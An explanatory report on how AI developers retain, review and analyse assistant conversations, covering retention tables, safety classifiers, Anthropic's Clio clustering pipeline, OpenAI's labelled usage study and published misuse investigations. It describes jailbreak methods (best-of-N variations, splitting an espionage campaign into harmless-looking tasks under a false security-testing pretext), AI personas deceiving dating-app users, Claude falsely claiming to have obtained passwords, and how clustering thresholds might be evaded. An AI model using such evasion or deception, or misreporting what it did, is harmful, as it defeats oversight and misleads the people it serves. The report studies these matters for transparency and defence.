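# What AI Developers Know from Assistant Conversations: Logging, Monitoring and Usage Analytics

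## What developers keep from conversations and what one session can see

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that people talk to through an app. The model normally works from one conversation at a time when it writes an answer. The company that runs it (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini) usually stores the transcript with many others, and can later search, score, count and compare them. The model and the company are easy to confuse when people ask what "the AI" knows about its users, because the term can refer to either.

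A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Training sets these numbers, and answering a question does not change them. The context window is the text the model can use while it writes, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any files the user has attached. A session is one conversation between a user and an assistant, which the model normally processes without access to other users' conversations. The log store is the developer's collection of saved conversations and the account data, flags and summaries attached to them.

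A popular assistant runs as thousands of copies at once, each with the same weights loaded onto different chips. The copies have the same training, but each session has its own context window. If a user in Lyon tells one copy about her divorce, her words enter the context window of that session. The copy that answers someone in Osaka a second later has the same weights as before and only the Osaka conversation in its context window. For the divorce to reach the Osaka session, someone would have to place the Lyon text in that context window or train on the text and load the new weights everywhere. Memory features use the first method and training uses the second, and both depend on the developer having kept something from the conversation.

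A session can leave data on the machine that served it. OpenAI explained in November 2026, in its rules for the API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model), that it may keep encrypted intermediate calculations on that machine for up to 24 hours. This saves computing when a later request begins with the same text, and it does not change the model's weights.

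A session can also start with information that isn't on the screen. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* (version of 25 November 2026), a user who opens a temporary chat chooses whether ChatGPT may use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. Even with these switched off, OpenAI may still use limited information from prior conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Similarly, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini still uses the last 24 hours of a temporary chat as context. These features draw on the user's own past and not on other people's conversations.

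### The path of one message

Suppose an employee of a small drug company asks an assistant to soften an unpublished press release announcing that a trial has failed.

The app sends the request to the developer's servers, along with the earlier turns of the conversation and any memory or instructions that apply. One copy of the model produces an answer and then has no further part in that exchange. The answer appears on the employee's screen.

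In a regular chat the developer then saves the transcript, which lets the employee reopen it the next day. The record can hold much more than the two messages. The data Google collects through Gemini includes uploaded files, information from connected apps, device identifiers and the model's intermediate steps. Google also collects a location, which it broadens before storage to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. This obscures where the employee was sitting, but the company's name remains in the press release.

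An automated safety classifier may also process the conversation, scoring the text for policy violations or danger. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as it stood on 10 July 2026, allows the company to keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A record that the classifier judged a chat to be a violation can therefore remain for five years after the chat itself is deleted.

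A person may also read the transcript. As of 28 October 2026, OpenAI permitted authorised staff and contractors to view user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve its models.

The conversation may also be counted in usage statistics. Anthropic runs a system named Clio that groups conversations and summarises the groups. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* (Anthropic, November 2025 version) describes a research use in which employees have no access to raw conversations and only groups above a minimum size produce results. Under that design, the employee's request would add one to the count for a category such as editing business documents. Anthropic runs a separate version for safety work, whose results a small number of authorised staff can link to individual accounts.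 OpenAI's privacy policy for South Korea (2026) also allows the company to aggregate or de-identify personal data (remove names and other identifying details) to analyse how people use its services. OpenAI commits not to re-identify the data unless the law requires it.

Conversations may also be used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (3 June 2026 version) allows training on individual users' chats unless they opt out, after steps to reduce the personal information in the data. Users could easily miss an exception to the opt-out, which is that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. If a user clicked thumbs up on the softened press release, for example, what they had written about the failed trial could be used for training. Anthropic's privacy policy effective 8 July 2026 has a comparable exception, which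 allows chats flagged for safety review to be used to improve models even if the user has opted out of training. This is according to the text recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

Finally, the employee may delete the chat. It disappears from the visible history at once, but the developer's other copies take longer to delete, and some remain. Anthropic will not use a deleted chat in future training, but it does not remove the text from training runs already in progress or from models already trained. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, and OpenAI published an explanation for its users.

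OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide during 2024. The company completed 739,248 of them, about 98%, in whole or in part, but this figure does not separate full erasure from erasure with exceptions.

### How long each copy lasts

The three companies' published retention rules for consumers are hard to compare because each company divides up the data differently. In the table, OpenAI's retention periods come from its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and the others come from the Anthropic and Google documents already named. The dates are those of the document versions used.

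| Kind of chat | OpenAI, 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, 10 July 2026 | Google, 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed period; the user can delete them at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes | No period given for consumers' Incognito chats | 72 hours |
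| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days, unless already de-identified and separated from the account, or needed for security or legal reasons | Gone from back-end storage within 30 days, with exceptions for law, disputes and policy violations | No number of days given; Google refers users to its general retention rules |
| Chats read by reviewers | No separate period given | No separate period given; flagged chats up to 2 years, their scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years, separated from the account, even if the user deletes the original |
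| Chats allowed for training | No separate period given | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No separate period given |

OpenAI gives no separate retention period for reviewed chats and training data, which does not mean that they are deleted immediately. A user cannot work out from the retention rules when the last copy will be deleted. Google does state a rule for reviewed chats, though it appears less favorable to the user than OpenAI's lack of one. Google separates a reviewed chat from the user's account before passing it to outside reviewers. This protects the user's identity, but Google also gives it as the reason that deleting one's activity does not delete the reviewed copy.

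Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, while OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days. Google makes an exception for chats sent with feedback. When users who have turned off activity saving submit feedback, they also send up to the last 24 hours of their chats, and Google may keep reviewed feedback and the attached conversations for up to three years.

Anthropic recently extended retention to five years for people who allow training (Anthropic, 2025). The change applies only to new or resumed chats, and existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose. The five-year period also covers feedback, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

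The companies set all of these rules for themselves. The rules show how long a company allows itself to keep a chat, but they cannot confirm that any particular chat has been deleted.

### What business plans and zero data retention exclude

The default on training is reversed for business customers. OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or from its API, unless the organisation chooses to share it. Anthropic processes business customers' content under their contracts rather than its consumer privacy policy. Google warns that work and school accounts may have different terms from those in the table.

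By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* (version of 8 June 2026) sets the same 30-day period for API inputs and outputs, and for organisations' Incognito chats unless the company's systems flag them. Products such as Claude for Work keep saved chats so that people can continue them. The two-year and seven-year limits for flagged material also apply to businesses.

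An employer with an eligible ChatGPT Enterprise plan can also retrieve its staff's temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance interface, according to OpenAI. If the drug company had such a plan, it could retrieve the employee's temporary chat during that period even after the employee no longer could.

A zero data retention agreement goes further, barring the developer from keeping a customer's conversations after processing them, subject to stated exceptions. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not retain prompts or responses once it has processed a request, and that its personnel cannot review them.

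Zero retention requires OpenAI's prior approval and has exceptions. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Features designed to store data, such as uploaded files, batch jobs and saved conversations, may continue to do so. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for specific models after written notice. Depending on the arrangement, it may then store content in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it, or store content that its classifiers flag and let people review it.

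Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), in force since 9 June, requires 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for the company's Mythos-class models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offers them. Organisations that had negotiated zero retention must give it up in the workspaces where they want to use these models.

OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing, which it began testing with early customers in August and listed among its API options by November. Customers keep their content in storage they control. Automated systems check related interactions together, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. The company is also developing a version that keeps the content in OpenAI's own storage, encrypted with keys the customer holds.

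### Who could know what the conversations jointly contain

The two companies disagree about who should hold the text, but they give similar reasons for wanting to analyse it in bulk. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A single variation may look like noise, and the attack becomes visible only when a system compares them. OpenAI likewise cites people who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

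The same reasoning applies to conversations with nothing wrong in them. Suppose an employee of a drug company softens a press release, a colleague asks for help with a CV, and a supplier asks for advice about a cancelled order. Each session is ordinary, but together they suggest that the company is in trouble before it has told anybody.

A unified knower is a person, organisation or system able to draw together what many separate conversations contain. Whether one exists is disputed. One view is that the developer knows, since it holds the records and has staff and tools to search them. A narrower view is that the developer knows only patterns, because its bulk analysis reports on groups rather than individuals. It may also be that nobody knows, if a transcript that no one has opened or compared informs no one. Finally, a model could know, if training, memory or access to the log store brought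 the contents together in one system.

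## The case that the developer is the one who knows

Developers regularly ban groups of accounts for behaviour that no single conversation would have revealed. To do this, staff have to compare conversations from different users, decide that they are related and work out which accounts produced them. These bans are therefore the best evidence that the developer knows things as a single entity.

On this view, a developer knows its users' conversations even if no one at the company has read them all. A bank knows its customers' balances in much the same way, even though no employee could recite them, because staff can look one up when they have a reason to. The developer also has software that helps staff decide which conversations to look at.

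### From a classifier score to a ban

OpenAI's enforcement process begins with automated systems that analyse what users write and how they behave, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Safety classifiers score the text, and hash-matching compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. *Transparency & content moderation* says that OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders. OpenAI accepts that classifiers may pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant.

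A flagged conversation joins a queue for human review. The reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The company is using more information here than the model normally has when it answers. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer examination.

Staff may then look for connected accounts. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, so it has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes investigations that span several accounts, in which the company's Threat Intelligence team compares usage patterns with external threat data. Investigators can link accounts through technical details as well as through conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and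 countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case in which investigators traced an account's logins to proxies (servers that hide where traffic comes from) that a banned network had also used.

OpenAI investigates only a small number of cases in depth, those that show signs of serious real-world harm, and staff assess these against structured criteria. A confirmed violation usually leads to a warning, a restriction or the loss of the account, and the user can appeal. Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity if it suspects them of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country.

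Some of this work leaves a written description of what an account did. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using automated safeguards and investigations, and produced a summary for each one, so at least for those accounts it has done more than store the text.

OpenAI also notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Its criteria are flexible, so the user need not have mentioned a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's earlier wording, which referred to "an imminent threat" and gave a small trained team authority to ban accounts. OpenAI does not always tell the police when it bans an account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged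 Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) showed that it had banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account without telling them.

Governments can also request user data from the developer. Under a policy in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI gives them user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Anthropic likewise asks for a subpoena, a warrant or other valid process. It also reports child sexual abuse material, without being asked, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

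An investigation can start from a public event as well as from a flag. After a publicly reported act of violence or terrorism, Anthropic's staff check for related harmful Claude outputs and follow the news for details such as the perpetrator's identity. Like every stage described above, this search is useful only if the company can trace a piece of text to the account that produced it.

### Clio with the accounts attached

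A safety classifier looks for kinds of abuse that somebody has anticipated, but Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, can find kinds that nobody thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool extracts facets, such as topic or language, from each conversation and groups conversations with similar facets into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster.

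When Anthropic uses Clio for research, two safeguards limit which clusters an analyst sees. The aggregation threshold sets a minimum number of accounts and conversations for each cluster. In the cluster audit, a model then reads the remaining summaries and removes every cluster that contains private information.

Anthropic drops both safeguards when it uses Clio for safety work, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say the company does this to identify users who violate its policies and take action against them. The threshold that protects small groups of users would also hide small groups of abusers, and the audit could remove details that investigators need.

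| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size for a cluster | Yes | No |
| Audit that removes clusters with private information | Yes | No |
| What staff can see | Clusters and their summaries | Clusters, with links to individual accounts |
| Who can see it | Analysts | A small number of authorised staff |
| API traffic | Left out of the published study | A subset of traffic on Anthropic's own API |
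| Trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements | Left out | Left out |

Clio also instructs its models to omit private information from their summaries, and Tamkin and colleagues do not list this among the protections dropped in safety runs. The instruction probably protects users less in those runs than in research, because staff who can see which account a summary came from can identify the user even if the summary leaves out their name.

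The best illustration is a spam network that Anthropic found in late September 2024, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper. Asking for search-engine keywords is an ordinary request. A florist might want to know which phrases people type when looking for wedding flowers. Clio brought up a large cluster in which many accounts asked for keywords about the same topic, using similarly structured prompts. None of the individual conversations violated Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them.

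A reviewer could have read any one of these conversations in full and found nothing to object to. The violation lay in how the conversations related to each other, so detecting it required comparing many accounts, which the copies of Claude that answered the requests could not do. Staff used the Clio cluster as a lead and reached their conclusion by examining the accounts. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically on the basis of a Clio cluster.

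Tamkin and colleagues report two other cases. In one, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic prohibits explicit content but doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the other, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude without permission. Several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio grouped them because it compares meaning.

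Staff can also start with a subject. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on the selection. Most of the results were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Some clusters led to further runs, limited manual reading and, in some cases, account removals. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its terms prohibit. Campaigning is legal, so account-linked analysis can reach users' lawful political activity as well as crime.

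It is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. No team of people could read millions of messages a day, but a model can do the first reading at that price, so the volume is a much weaker reason for thinking that nobody knows what is in them.

These cases show that Anthropic can trace a pattern across many users to the particular accounts behind it. They don't show how much abuse Clio finds, because Anthropic chose which successes to publish, and three successes could come from a system that catches most coordinated abuse or very little of it.

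### What investigators joined together, and what they could not see

Developers also publish threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covered a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud and the sale of AI-generated ransomware. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). The users of several accounts posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, using ChatGPT alongside other tools, including social media.

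The most detailed example is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it designated GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Its software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences.

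The attackers exploited the limits of a single session by having their software keep track of the whole attack while each copy of Claude worked on its own part. Anthropic's investigators then spent ten days putting the parts back together, banning accounts as they identified them. They estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with humans stepping in to approve decisions such as which stolen data to take. They also saw that requests had peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for a person. The team used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data.

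Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It found evidence that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams, but it didn't establish what those teams did. Even complete transcripts would not have been a reliable record of the attack, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic also learned of the campaign late, because the group had evaded detection long enough to launch it.

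The September 2026 report describes a case like the spam network that affected many more people. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 Claude-powered personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic concluded that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

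This is slightly too strong, because in a few sampled exchanges the model's written reasoning identified the harm before the model went on answering in character. But investigators understood the full scheme only when they combined the exchanges with the studio's software and documents. These showed, for instance, that the studio tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic therefore learned that these 25,000 people were talking to someone who did not exist, which many of them did not know.

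Linking accounts can also show that one person is behind what look like many separate users. Anthropic found an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news, including at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. Investigators could read the operator's remark that "no one knows the news is fake". They couldn't identify all the channels that published the material, and they found no proof that the party it favoured had directed or paid for it.

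Some users identify themselves in conversation even when they hide where they are connecting from. Operators in three Iranian state-aligned operations used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to hide their origin, but they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Anthropic then checked these details against public sources.

A Russian procurement manager was harder to detect because each request, whether for a price, a tender document or a list of suppliers, was mundane. Together, the requests described a way to route goods through China and Hong Kong to avoid European trade controls. For some of the orders, Anthropic could not confirm whether the final customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry.

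Such investigations also cover people's ordinary work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for attack drones, and had to examine all nine to find that eight had done only ordinary freelance work. In another investigation, staff reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions and identified about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

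This last search is the closest published parallel to the drug company with the failed trial. Clio groups similar conversations, so it would probably separate that company's conversations about a press release, a CV and a cancelled order. A search organised by institution could bring them together. Anthropic searched this way to look for biological risks, and nothing suggests that it has searched an ordinary company's conversations for commercial secrets, but the method would be much the same.

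The developer can even see confidential data from people who never chose to use its product. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Anthropic assesses that one of those customers is probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That customer believed it was sending data to Kimi when it uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to analyse one person's movements.

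Anthropic concludes from cases like these that AI providers will continue to learn things about threats that even governments don't know. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in being seen as vigilant. It selected the cases, made most of the attributions itself and describes the cases as its most notable and novel findings, so we can't infer from them how much it misses.

Some investigations also began with tips from outside Anthropic. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya. The dating-app studio had divided its work between several companies' models. Claude handled the personas' conversations, while other models produced images and suggested replies for the real people on the apps. Each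 developer could see only its own share until Anthropic passed on what it had found. If anyone knows the whole of an operation like that, it may be several companies sharing information.

Zero data retention creates another gap. One platform gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, and it used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic could still learn about the platform because the platform's developers discussed their customers in other accounts they used for their own work. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days, and users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners.

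### When there is no pattern to find

The main objection to this case is that comparing conversations works only when there is something to compare. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that because Clio finds patterns across many conversations, it is not useful for detecting a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

Dropping the aggregation threshold does not solve this. Clio groups conversations with k-means, a method that assigns every item to the nearest of a fixed number of groups. An unusual conversation will usually end up among others that it only loosely resembles, under a title that describes the majority. For example, one conversation about poisoning a relative might sit in a cluster about household chemicals, and a staff member who read the title would have no reason to open it.

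This objection would defeat the claim that the developer knows everything in its log store, but the claim here is narrower, and Clio is only one of the developer's tools. Safety classifiers can flag a conversation even if no other conversation resembles it. Anthropic's investigation of the virology platform began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. The request led staff to the platform, which served dozens of researchers.

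A rare conversation can also become easy to find later. Once the police or the press have named a suspect in an attack, investigators can look for that person's account instead of searching for a pattern. This works only if the company still has the conversation, and it comes too late to prevent the harm. But it would be strange to say that the company lacked access to information it could retrieve as soon as it had a name.

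The objection does hold for conversations that no classifier flags, no outsider asks about and no cluster makes visible. Many of these will break none of the developer's rules but still matter a great deal to the user. For example, the softened press release about the failed trial is valuable to anyone who trades the company's shares, but it violates no usage policy and looks like thousands of other requests to edit a business document. A search for the company's name would probably find it if the developer still had the text, but nothing in the enforcement process would prompt anyone to run one.

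## The case that the developer learns patterns, not people

Investigators have no reason to open most conversations, but developers still want to know what people use their assistants for, so they have built usage analytics. The builders of these systems argue that a company can learn a lot about its users as a group while its staff learn almost nothing about any one of them.

Similarly, a national statistics office can publish the number of divorced people in a district, and the analyst who prepares the figure doesn't need to know who they are.

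Tamkin and colleagues built Clio this way for both ethical and practical reasons. People tell Claude sensitive things about themselves and their employers, and reading such conversations all day is repetitive and sometimes distressing. The researchers compare Clio to Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term but not who searched for it.

The patterns can show a developer what people use an assistant for and how that varies by language. Clio sorted one million Claude conversations from October 2024 and put more than 10% of them under web and mobile app development. A separate run showed that people writing in Japanese or Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for the elderly. When they announced the tool, Tamkin and colleagues reported that it had also found groups of people asking for dream interpretations, crossword hints and the number of r's in "strawberry".

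A company can also improve its product using patterns alone. Anthropic staff quoted by the programmer Simon Willison wanted Claude to refuse fewer requests. They looked at the topics Clio had found, then hired people to write new data on those topics and generated more artificially, without using the actual conversations.

### One conversation's path through Clio

Clio has four privacy layers: an instruction to leave private information out of each conversation's summary, the aggregation threshold, a similar instruction for each cluster's description, and the cluster audit. They are easiest to understand by following one conversation through the system.

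Suppose the small drug company is called Bramwick Therapeutics and the employee uses a personal Claude account, since research runs exclude accounts on business plans. The employee pastes in a press release that announces the failure of Bramwick's trial of a colitis drug, names the drug and quotes the chief executive. The employee asks Claude to make the release sound less alarming and adds that they are afraid of losing their job.

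Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, so it may lose the context around this one at the first stage. The conversations about the colleague's CV and the supplier's cancelled order could easily fall outside the sample. If they do, no later stage can connect them with the press release.

Clio then extracts facets from each conversation. Ordinary code can count the turns, but a model has to work out what the conversation is about. In the 2024 version, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the transcript and answered a question about it, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", in at most two sentences. Its instructions were to omit names, locations, contact details and all other proper nouns.

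For the Bramwick conversation, the answer might be that the user wanted a press release about an unsuccessful clinical trial to sound more positive. This answer leaves out the company, the drug and the chief executive. It also leaves out the employee's fear, but only because the question was about the request. If the question had been about the user's mood, the answer would have included the fear and probably omitted the trial.

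The instruction to omit proper nouns does not always work. Tamkin and colleagues published several example summaries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to publication. One names Minecraft, and another names Jailbreak, a game on Roblox. Naming a popular game exposes nobody, but a model that includes a game's name could also include a company's, so the later layers are needed.

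The next step is to group the summaries. A separate model turns each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a request to soften bad trial results would end up near a request to reword a product recall, even if they shared few words. The model embeds the summary rather than the transcript, so details left out of the summary cannot affect the grouping.

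Clio groups the embeddings with k-means. The algorithm places k points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the embeddings and the centres of their clusters:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of the cluster that contains it. Anthropic chooses k based on the dataset's size and does not publish the values. Someone who knew these values could estimate how much coordinated traffic they could send before it formed its own visible cluster.

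Tamkin and colleagues assume about 100 conversations per cluster when they estimate the cost of a run. The Bramwick conversation would probably join others about editing company announcements. From this point on, Clio describes only the group.

Clio now applies the aggregation threshold, which counts accounts as well as conversations. If the employee had asked for 200 versions of the press release in 200 separate chats, these might form a cluster with enough conversations, but Clio would discard it because they all came from one account.

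A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version, then names and describes each remaining cluster. It reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, which helps it identify what sets the cluster apart. In a cluster of 100, the Bramwick summary has a 50% chance of being included. The model is prompted to choose a name of at most ten words that fits most of the summaries. The name might be "Edit and rewrite corporate press releases", which would also leave out the failed trial.

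In the cluster audit, a model scores each cluster's name and description from 1 to 5 for privacy. Text that identifies a person scores 1, and text that could identify a particular company scores 2. Text that narrows the subject down to a few thousand people scores 3, which is acceptable. Tamkin and colleagues count information about small organisations, such as a business with 15 employees, as private. A title like "Soften news of a failed colitis trial at a small Danish biotech" would therefore probably fail the audit, even though it names nobody.

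Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, because an analyst cannot make much sense of a list of thousands. It sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges the duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent category and renames the parents to match what they contain. The number of clusters is multiplied by the same factor at each step up the hierarchy, (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)), where n_base and n_top are the numbers of clusters at the bottom and the top and L is the number of levels. If a three-level hierarchy has 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100.

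The Bramwick cluster might fall under "Write and edit business communications", which might in turn fall under "Support business strategy and operations". An analyst can browse these titles on a map or a tree and see how each cluster breaks down by language or length, in totals that count the employee's conversation as one.

The published examples lose detail in the same way. One WildChat user wanted a caption for a video titled "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing". In the summary, this became a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses. The cluster was about captions for "diverse topics", and the top category was about digital marketing in general.

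Most of the protection therefore comes from discarding information. An analyst who sees only "Edit and rewrite corporate press releases" cannot trace it back to Bramwick. But Clio still writes its titles in free text, which makes it difficult to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy. Anthropic relies instead on the combination of layers and on tests of what gets through them.

### OpenAI's fixed labels

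*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT use, avoids free text altogether. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. It excluded business plans, deleted chats, logged-out users, banned or deactivated accounts and anyone who gave their age as under 18. Opting out of training also kept users out of the study, though the setting's name does not suggest this.

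A language model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information from the messages. Another model, usually GPT-5 mini, then reads the chosen message and the ten before it, because a message can mean very little by itself. In the study's example, a user writes only "10 more", and the earlier messages show that they want more cultural activities to do with teenagers.

The model then picks labels from fixed lists. One label records whether the message seems to be part of paid work, and another places it in one of 24 topics. A third records whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is expressing a view. The most detailed list has 333 categories of work activity, which the researchers adapted from a job survey sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The model also rates how well the exchange went.

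In this system, the Bramwick message would probably count as work, as "Edit or Critique Provided Text", and as a request to do something. None of these labels can contain Bramwick's name or any other name in the press release, even if Privacy Filter missed them all. Choosing one of 333 categories conveys at most log₂ 333, or about 8.4 bits, of information, roughly what a computer uses to store a single letter.

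The labels were enough to show a large change in how people use ChatGPT. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

Chatterji and colleagues did not see the content of users' messages, so they checked their classifiers against human judgement on WildChat. Anthropic's staff read 200 Claude conversations to check Clio's summaries, so the claim that Clio works without human readers applies to its normal use but not to all of its testing.

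The study also set a minimum group size of 100 users for a separate analysis of the jobs and education of about 130,000 users. An outside vendor obtained employment data gathered from public sources and worked in a data clean room, where two parties can run calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. The data partner and a committee of six coauthors both had to approve each query.

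If the group contained 99 anaesthesiologists, for example, the clean room would hide their result or combine them with other medical professionals. The vendor deleted the employment data when the study ended.

A calculation like this requires software to match ChatGPT users with their jobs. The system therefore has to handle information about individuals, and the clean room protects them by restricting the output.

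### Fixed categories or open clusters

| | Clio, research runs | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The conversation up to its latest turn | One message and the ten before it, each cut off at 5,000 characters |
| When it removes private details | While summarising | Before classifying |
| What it produces | Free-text summaries, then titles for groups | Labels from fixed lists |
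| Smallest group reported | Undisclosed minimums for accounts and conversations | 100 users, in the employment analysis |

Fixed categories are safer for users because a label can reveal very little private information. But they only cover what the researchers thought of in advance. If thousands of people suddenly asked how many r's are in "strawberry", their questions might fall under "Mathematical Calculation" or "Specific Info" on OpenAI's list, and no one would notice the trend. A list like this would also have hidden the spam network that Clio found, because requests for search-engine keywords would have looked like a small increase in marketing or writing.

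The choice of categories can hide a whole kind of use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of WildChat, criticises AI companies for publishing usage reports that never mention erotic or pornographic content. None of OpenAI's 24 topics is about sex, so an erotic story could count as "Write Fiction" and a sexual role-play as "Games and Role Play". Neither a reader of the results nor an analyst with access only to the labels could tell how common these uses were.

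Open clusters can pick up these uses without anyone naming them first, but they give unreliable counts. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Varied phrasing in the model's summaries can split a single topic across several clusters. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to meet the threshold, which can put unrelated activities under one title. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics.

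Suppose Anthropic wanted to know how many people use Claude to soften bad news for investors. The size of a cluster about press releases would be a poor estimate, because it would miss similar requests in other clusters and include announcements of good news. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and open clusters to see what each category contains. Clio can do both, since an analyst can also give it multiple-choice questions and have it count the answers.

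In either design, the developer learns the answers to the questions that somebody decided to ask. It therefore matters who gets to ask them.

### Outside researchers write the questions

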